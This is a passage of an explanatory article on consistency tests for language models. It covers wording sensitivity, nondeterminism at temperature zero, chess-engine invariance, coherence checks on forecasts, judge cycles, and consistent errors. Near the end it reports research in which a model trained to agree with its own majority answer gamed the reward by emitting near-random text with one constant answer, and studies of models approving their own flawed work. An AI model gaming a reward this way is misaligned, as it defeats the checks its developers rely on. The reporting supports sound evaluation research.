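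Wording nevertheless has an effect of its own. Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. In the other combination, the model got almost every question wrong, which left little room for disagreement. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within one wording. The difference of 10.6 points is the average of (p − q)² over pairs of wordings, where p and q are the probabilities of a correct answer under each wording. The root-mean-square difference between those probabilities was therefore about 33 points.

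Cho and colleagues checked for randomness differently, by rerunning each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They concluded from these figures that randomness was not a major problem, but the published distribution implies that a test that had failed once failed again only about 60% of the time. Roughly 7% of all tests would then fail on one run and pass on the next, and if only chance separates the runs, about as many should pass and then fail. They did not rerun the tests that had passed, so they could not count how many would then fail. They also did not compare two answers to the same question, which is the baseline needed to measure how often results change by chance.

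Repeating a failed test is a poor way to separate real faults from false alarms. Among the violations people had checked, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, but so did 46% of the false alarms due to bad rewrites. If a rewrite has changed the question, a good model will give a different answer from the original every time. False alarms due to bad comparisons were much less persistent, with at most 11% of any kind failing all ten times.

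### What does temperature zero remove?

At temperature zero, the program uses greedy decoding, which means it always picks the model's most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

Rounding errors remain because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises work by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, on why this affects language models. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the calculations. The same question may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy.

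These differences are usually far too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply may then change too. Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding to run four model configurations twice on 902 school arithmetic questions, which had 6,596 wordings in all. Between the two runs, 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed, about equally often for better and for worse. This noise accumulates when each question has several wordings. For Qwen3 8B, 2.2% of individual results changed, but the number of wordings answered correctly changed for 11.6% of the questions.

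Fully repeatable output is possible, but it slows the model. The deterministic mode in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) causes an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the earlier Thinking Machines version. According to *LLM-42* (2026), such modes are mostly used for debugging and verification. People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't rely on having one. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied even under hosted settings that should have been deterministic.

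A repeatable answer does not mean that the model was sure of it. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, and assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.4 in another. At temperature zero it is always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so a modest shift looks like a complete reversal. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.55, it would be right both times and the test would miss a much larger shift. Testing at temperature zero makes sense if people will use the model that way. Otherwise it is better to keep the ordinary temperature and average over several runs. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging reduces the noise without changing the expected score. Fixing the random seed also preserves the expected score, but Wang considers it brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

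### Running a sound consistency test

An evaluator should ask each original and each rewrite at least twice, with every run in a fresh session, to get a baseline for both wordings. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, reports the variation between runs of its original prompts beside the effect of paraphrasing them. The evaluator should mix the repeats with the main runs, because a later rerun may use different software. Faghih and colleagues had to leave one model out of their greedy baseline for that reason. The evaluator should also check that the provider isn't returning stored replies, which would make the model look more consistent than it is.

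Testing several wordings of each question helps distinguish an answer that is generally unstable from one that changed because of a single awkward sentence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses three wordings to test whether models' probability estimates fit together as the laws of probability require. A mismatch that changes sign between wordings suggests sensitivity to wording, while one that persists in all three suggests that the estimates themselves are incompatible. If wording contributes variance σ² to a single measurement, it still contributes σ²/3 to the average of three, which the paper subtracts before estimating the persistent part.

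An evaluator can test two wordings without more runs than an ordinary benchmark by using only half of the questions. Faghih and colleagues calculated how this would affect the results. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings almost always came within five points of their full-data values. On smaller benchmarks the estimates were often worse. Repeating every question would require more runs, but an evaluator can estimate the baseline from a random subset.

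People then need to check random samples of the violations and of the passes. Zhou and colleagues' audit of their logic test, for instance, covered only violations. Suppose that 1,000 pairs produce 200 violations and 800 passes, and that reviewers examine 100 of each. They find that 62 of the violations are real and that five of the passes should have been violations. The estimated number of real violations is

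200 × 0.62 + 800 × 0.05 = 124 + 40 = 164.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the passes. Finding five missed violations in a sample of 100 passes is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, or between 18 and 90 missed violations in total. Reviewers should decide whether two questions are equivalent before they see the model's answers, and at least two people should judge some of the same pairs to measure how often they agree.

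Consistent accuracy already requires matching each rewrite with its original. This matching also makes the analysis more sensitive, because it removes much of the variation in difficulty between questions. Wang illustrates this by comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, the models must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Matching the problems lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

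Ten rewrites of one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence, just as the 50 versions of each GSM-Symbolic template were not. With m rewrites per question and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of pairs is worth only

number of pairs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 questions with ten rewrites each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 182. The margin of error on a violation rate of 20% is then almost 6 points, not 2.5. An evaluator can account for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, each with all its rewrites, and recalculating the result each time. The range of results gives the margin of error.

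The test report should show accuracy, consistent accuracy and the rerun baseline side by side. The model in the arithmetic example has an accuracy of 90% on the originals and 80% on the rewordings. Its consistent accuracy is 72%, compared with 81% when it answers the originals twice. The report should also show the violation rate of 26% next to its baseline of 25%.

Evaluators also need to state how many wordings the test used, since adding wordings can only lower the share of questions answered correctly in every one. For the median model in Faghih and colleagues' study, accuracy on MMLU was 70.6%, but only 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly in every wording and 87.2% in at least one. Two models can rank differently on these measures. On a benchmark of using software tools, GPT-5.4 Mini and the small Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average over all wordings. GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6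 points ahead on questions answered correctly in all five wordings, but 6.8 points behind on those answered correctly in at least one. Qwen could be the better choice where a program checks each answer and can try again, while GPT-5.4 Mini is safer where nobody checks.

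## What can be checked when nobody knows the answer?

On an ordinary benchmark, a consistency test supplements a score the evaluator already has. In other settings, it may be the only test available. The model may be better than anyone who could mark its answers, as the best chess programs are. The question may be about an event that has not happened yet, such as an election, or may call for a judgement on which informed people disagree, such as whether to grant a suspect bail. A metamorphic relation still applies, because it holds between the correct answers to several questions even when nobody knows those answers.

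### Chess positions that should have the same rating

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess better than any human. Leela rates each position between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Nobody can say with confidence whether a complicated position should be rated 0.3 or 0.5, but even an amateur can name some changes to it that should leave the rating the same.

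If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, the board's orientation makes no difference, so one can rotate or reflect the board freely. In any position, one can swap White's and Black's set-ups. Playing a forced move, the only one the rules allow, shouldn't change the rating because the player had no choice. Playing Leela's recommended move should hardly change it either, since the rating already assumes best play.

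For the rotation check, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions, and recorded the largest difference. For each of the other checks, they used 400,000 positions from a database of games.

| Check | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
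| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position (sides swapped) | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences are common and mostly harmless. A difference of 0.5 is serious because it is the gap between a certain draw and an even chance of a win or a draw. When two ratings differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Such failures are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. The rate for rotated boards is high partly because it is based on the largest of several differences, which exceeds a threshold more often than a single difference does.

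Some of these failures could lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

More computation reduces the failures only slowly. Leela rates a position by exploring possible continuations. When the researchers let it explore eight times as many, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling. If that trend continued, removing 99% of the failures would require exploring at least 160 times as many continuations.

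Random sampling also misses many of the worst failures. For rotated boards, Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest rating differences so far. Ratings differed by more than 0.75 on 0.09% of the boards it tried, compared with 0.01% of random boards, and a second run reached 0.2%. But differences above 0.05 were less common, at about 9% compared with 15%. The algorithm is useful for finding rare, large errors, but its failure rates don't show how often errors occur in ordinary play.

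### Early tests of forecasts and legal judgements

The same researchers tested two language models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on forecasting questions that would not resolve for years. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. Forecasts for an event and its opposite are strongly inconsistent if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

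GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of these pairs and on 12.5% of the sets of paraphrases. Its predictions went too far in the wrong direction on 16% of the questions about quantities that can only move one way, for example by forecasting that the 100 metres record would get slower over the years. GPT-3.5 did much worse on all three checks. Repeating the identical question produced less than 20% as many strong violations as paraphrasing it, so most of the paraphrase violations were not random.

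GPT-4's worst result was 58.8% on Bayes' rule, which requires

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. This figure isn't comparable with the others. The score for this check is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as strong.

Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its strong violations on the negation check to 2.9%. Violations rose to 17.3% for paraphrases and 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each rise amounts to only five sets of questions and could be due to chance, but there was no sign that greater consistency on one check carried over to the others.

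Legal decisions are hard to check for a different reason. If a court refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have offended again if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, then changed the number of earlier crimes or switched the current charge between a minor and a serious offence. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The rule that a worse record should never help a suspect comes from fairness rather than logic, though few people would dispute it.

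They also tested a small model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. But when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. As in chess, a targeted search found many more failures than random sampling did.

### How good are AI forecasters now?

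The models of 2023 forecast poorly, but the best systems of 2026 are close to professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

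Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024.

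An evaluator can't use a professional's forecast as an answer key for the best systems, and the real outcome may be years away. But an evaluator can see a contradiction between two forecasts as soon as the system has made them.

### What does a contradiction cost?

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its opposite 0.55, and will trade at those prices. A contract that pays £1 if the event happens then costs £0.60, and one that pays £1 if it doesn't costs £0.55. An opponent sells the forecaster both contracts for £1.15. Exactly one pays out, so the forecaster gets £1 back and loses £0.15 whatever happens.

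If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the opponent buys instead of selling. At prices of £0.40 and £0.50, the opponent pays £0.90 for both contracts and is certain to collect £1.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that an evaluator can therefore test a model's forecasts for coherence by looking for a guaranteed profit, without knowing any outcomes.

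### The arbitrage measure

Forecasts can conflict in many ways, so an evaluator needs a common unit to compare the conflicts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure each conflict by the profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. At fixed prices the arbitrageur could make unlimited profit by repeating the bet, so they assume a market in which trading moves the price.

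Let F(xᵢ) be the forecaster's probability for question xᵢ, which serves as the opening price. The arbitrageur moves that price to pᵢ and then receives

log pᵢ − log F(xᵢ) if the answer turns out to be yes,

log(1 − pᵢ) − log(1 − F(xᵢ)) if it turns out to be no.

A conditional question whose condition never comes about pays nothing. The arbitrage measure V for n related questions is

V = max over p₁, …, pₙ of [ min over ω of (total payment to the arbitrageur) ],

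where each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and ω ranges over all the combinations of answers that logic allows. For each possible choice of prices, one finds the outcome that pays the arbitrageur least. V is the highest of these minimum profits, and it is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

For a question x and its opposite ¬x, the measure has an exact formula:

V = −2 log( √[F(x)(1 − F(¬x))] + √[(1 − F(x))F(¬x)] ).

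With forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, V is about 0.023. The arbitrageur moves the two prices to 0.526 and 0.474, which add up to 1, and earns 0.023 whether or not the event happens. This is less than the earlier loss of 0.15 because the prices move against the arbitrageur.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.10, but their V is 0.057. This makes sense for many decisions, since a risk of 1% and a risk of 11% may call for very different precautions.

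### Which checks predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took some questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles. Because the outcomes were already known, they could compare consistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

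The table shows the correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score for some of the checks. A value near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | What it requires | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) fits the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
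| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) fits the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did best on both sets of questions, possibly because they are hard to pass by hedging. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecast for both events together is 0.5.

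These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and some of the ten checks would probably have looked good by chance. More capable models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. An alternative measure correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. It compares the inconsistency with the random variation expected from a forecaster who estimates every probability by sampling from one coherent model of the world.

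Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship in 15 newer models, using a test that covers every contradiction in a group of forecasts at once. They divided a share's next-day return into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 possible combinations in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. An opponent could buy a third of a unit of each range and sell a third of a unit of the combination for a guaranteed profit of 0.011.

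The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A large gap in consistency therefore need not mean a large gap in accuracy, although the rankings of the models on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Differences in consistency were statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for differences in the Brier score.

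For GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Adding the company's name and a recent headline about it, which a user might reasonably do, also made the forecasts less coherent.

### Does removing contradictions improve forecasts?

If two forecasts conflict, at least one is wrong, but resolving the conflict does not necessarily improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the arbitrageur's consistent prices. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they were not reliably more accurate or better on other checks.

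*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction moves both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse.

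Even so, the correction always improves the two forecasts taken together. Their total squared error depends on the result:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Does not win by 1% | 0.41 | 0.405 |

The total falls in every case, but when the candidate doesn't win by 1%, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.20. The guarantee covers the group of questions, not each question in it. This may be why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain, since they kept only the corrected forecast for the original question in each group.

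Yuan and colleagues' method uses the reasoning behind the forecasts to decide which forecasts to change. For each question, a language model writes related ones: the opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons. A smaller model, a version of Qwen3.6 trained for the task, then reads all the forecasts and the reasons for them, and revises the probabilities. Its training penalised inaccurate forecasts, contradictions, and large departures from the original forecasts, with about equal weight on each.

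On 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, the method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The researchers also tested simpler alternatives and versions of the method with one part removed. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that don't add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
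|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| No related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| No reasoning | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Smallest consistent correction | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

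The gain in accuracy hardly depended on consistency. It was about the same without the penalty for contradictions, and also when the model saw ten forecasts of one question instead of forecasts of related questions. Most of the gain disappeared when the model could not read the reasoning, so it seems to have come from weighing the evidence better. The method still made forecasts much more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy. Yuan and colleagues warn that simple corrections can reduce accuracy, as happened when they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts. However, the smallest correction that made the forecasts consistent also made them slightly more accurate.

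### Training on outcomes

Training a model to forecast real events can make it more consistent even if nobody rewards consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, mainly on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded it for correct answers and for stating appropriate confidence in them. They then ran the ten checks on the model, using questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028.

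Average arbitrage profit fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement, which doesn't match its detailed results. Nine of the ten checks improved. Average profit fell from 0.016 to 0.004 on the "and" check, and from 0.010 to 0.003 on the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

Results on the negation check got worse, with arbitrage profit rising 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. The higher figure is what an arbitrageur would earn from a forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.50 and its opposite 0.74. A model can evidently become a better forecaster while getting worse at following one of the simplest rules of probability. This is less surprising because negation was a poor guide to accuracy on Paleka and colleagues' news questions. An evaluator who relied on that check alone would have concluded that the training had failed.

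Other researchers propose rewarding coherence directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) suggests using Dutch books as a training objective, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty that increases smoothly with the violation. Paleka and colleagues caution that a model trained this way might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having an opponent look for new checks that the model is likely to fail.

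### Circular preferences in model judges

Many evaluators use a language model to decide which of two texts is better, a question that often has no agreed answer. They can still check whether the model's preferences are transitive. If it prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle and don't identify a best summary.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 30 articles, the models compared eight summaries in pairs on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight summaries make 56 groups of three, each of which could form a cycle.

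Depending on the judge and the criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups formed cycles on average. Yet between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one. Much of this contrast is arithmetic, because an article with a single cycle has a rate of just 1/56, or 1.8%. If each group had an independent 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, the share of articles with at least one would be

1 − 0.992⁵⁶ ≈ 36%.

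This is close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found for Llama when it judged coherence, the combination with the 0.8% rate.

For Mistral Small, the cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. Its average rate for coherence was 4.1%. If cycles were spread at random, about 90% of the articles would have at least one at that rate, but only half did. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 groups (30%) formed cycles, more than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The average does not show that the judge's preferences on that article were useless for ranking the summaries.

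A judge can produce a cycle without misreading any of the summaries. The instructions allowed only "A" or "B", so a judge that found three summaries equally good still had to pick one from each pair, and arbitrary picks can easily form a cycle. Allowing ties would help separate these cases from real contradictions.

Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest preferences needed to remove the cycles. For coherence, the repaired rankings agreed with human ratings no better overall than a count of how often each summary won. They recommend using the cycles to identify articles that a person should review.

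## Can a model be consistent and still wrong?

A program that replies "Unknown" to every logic question passes every invariance test, because its answer never changes. A language model can be consistently wrong in a less obvious way, by making the same mistake however a question is worded. The main objection to consistency tests is that they miss such mistakes, which matters most when there is no answer key to check against.

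### Which relations catch a constant answer?

A relation catches a constant answer only if it sometimes requires the answer to change, as when the evaluator asks about nine pens instead of six or negates a yes-or-no question. The constant answer "Unknown" is harder to catch because it also passes the negation test. One relation that catches it adds the conclusion to the premises. If the original premises left the conclusion open, the new ones guarantee it, so the correct answer changes from Unknown to True. If the original premises proved or disproved the conclusion, the first "Unknown" was already wrong. A model that answers "Unknown" both times has therefore made at least one error, which the evaluator can detect without an answer key.

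Other errors go undetected even by relations that require the answer to change. Suppose a model misreads the price of a pack of three pens as £3 instead of £2. It answers £6 for six pens and £9 for nine. Both answers are wrong, but the second is one and a half times the first, as it should be. In general, a set of answers passes every consistency test if it would be correct in some imaginary world that obeys the same rules, such as one where the packs cost £3.

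A model's false answers can be as consistent as its true ones. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can name Sydney in every paraphrase, reject "Canberra is the capital" and accept "Canberra is not the capital". A follow-up question can expose the error only if it involves something the model gets right, such as where Australia's parliament sits. The evaluator also needs to know that the country's parliament sits in its capital, which isn't true everywhere. The Dutch parliament sits in The Hague, although the capital is Amsterdam.

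### How common are consistent errors?

Models repeated the same wrong answer in 14% to 22% of the LGMT pairs, and in 27% of the LLMORPH tests the original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that persist when a model answers the same question many times. For each wrong answer given at temperature zero, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as consistent if all 16 meant the same thing.

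They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The researchers repeated each question in only one wording, so some of the consistent errors might have disappeared if the question had been paraphrased.

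Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting errors, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees this result, because a consistent error is one on which the repeated answers agree. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a more informative result, scoring only 0.53 to 0.75 on consistent errors. The best probes of the model's activations scored 0.75 to 0.86.

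Adding a probe of a second model while that model read the answer raised those scores to between 0.81 and 0.93, although training the probes required answers already labelled right or wrong. A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But the Llama model is much larger, and two models of similar strength might share more errors.

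### Does agreement between runs predict a right answer?

Agreement can be good evidence that an answer is correct, but it isn't proof. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools. Each agent attempted 200 questions ten times each. The questions required facts from several documents, which the agents could search for and retrieve. Mehta called a question consistent for an agent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed at least four.

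The four agents were 82% to 87% accurate on questions where they behaved consistently and 41% to 65% accurate on those where they did not. Some of this gap arises because agents tend to behave consistently and answer correctly on easy questions. Mehta therefore grouped the questions by the four agents' average accuracy. On the 132 easiest, the gap ranged from 16.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 36 hardest, three of the four agents were 4 to 6 points less accurate when they behaved consistently.

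Much of this reversal came from the grading. Agents were consistent on hard questions in 61 cases, and the grading program marked 52 of them wrong. In about 30% of those 52, the agent had given a correct answer in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the key was "Pasek & Paul". The remaining 70% were real consistent errors. With a more lenient comparison, all four agents were 9 to 16 points more accurate when they were consistent than when they were not. The way Mehta grouped the questions probably added to the problem, because a question looks hard if the program keeps rejecting correct answers to it.

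After adjustment for question difficulty, consistency still predicted accuracy moderately well for Gemini and weakly for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but not for Claude. The raw association can still help someone decide whether to trust an answer, because disagreement between runs is a sign that the question is difficult. But the weaker adjusted results give less reason to expect that making an agent more consistent would make it more accurate.

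Mehta also compared two ways of using three runs. One takes the majority answer, and the other answers only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered when all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
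| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but it left many questions unanswered. For Gemini, three matching answers were hardly more reliable than one, even though its accuracy was 86.5% on questions where its actions were consistent. The kind of agreement that is informative therefore depends on the model.

### When a model approves its own work

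Agents often check their own output before they submit it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models produce and judge work by the same standard. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and a list of attributes, then judges whether the example has them. A Gemini 2.5 model gave a football pitch's six-yard line as an example, listed attributes such as being clearly marked, and then judged that the line did not have all of them.

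These tests need no answer key, and their results varied widely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40 on the "None of the above" test and 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept and then recognise it as valid.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then examined how often the models repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on a medical exam, they found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. A 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

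With only ten models, the evidence is limited (p = 0.036). Individual models did not detectably make more mistakes on the concepts they applied most consistently. The pattern across models may also reflect a tendency to approve answers. A model that approves almost anything will look consistent whenever its own work is supposed to pass, and it may also miss omissions in medical advice. The association became much weaker without the test that checks whether a model will produce and then endorse an answer with an incomplete reason. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to approve.

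Their result is compatible with Mehta's finding that a model is usually more reliable on the questions where its own runs agree. That finding doesn't imply that the model whose runs agree most often is the most reliable one.

### What happens when agreement earns a reward?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for matching a reference answer. Without a reference answer, developers can reward the model for matching its own most common answer instead. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that reached the most common answer earned a reward.

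With two of the three sets of training problems, a model trained this way reached roughly the same peak accuracy on new problems as one trained on the correct answers. With the third and harder set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, the kind of constant answer that defeats an invariance test. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal for such a reward, because identical answers always agree.

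Even on a single problem, the reward strengthens whichever answer is already most common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the size of this effect. If the most common answer has probability p, fully optimising for the reward changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. Suppose e^(1/β) is 2, and the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. After one round, the wrong answer has a probability of 57% and the correct one 25%. After three rounds, the figures are 84% and 9%. A real update moves only part of this distance, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise concludes that the likeliest answer approaches certainty even if it is wrong.

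In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original answer. In longer training on about 17,000 problems, rewards based on agreement or confidence raised accuracy at first and later lowered it. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

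The starting model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that rewarding the majority answer produced lasting improvement only in models with extra training in mathematics. A general model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output.

### Why wrong votes can still help

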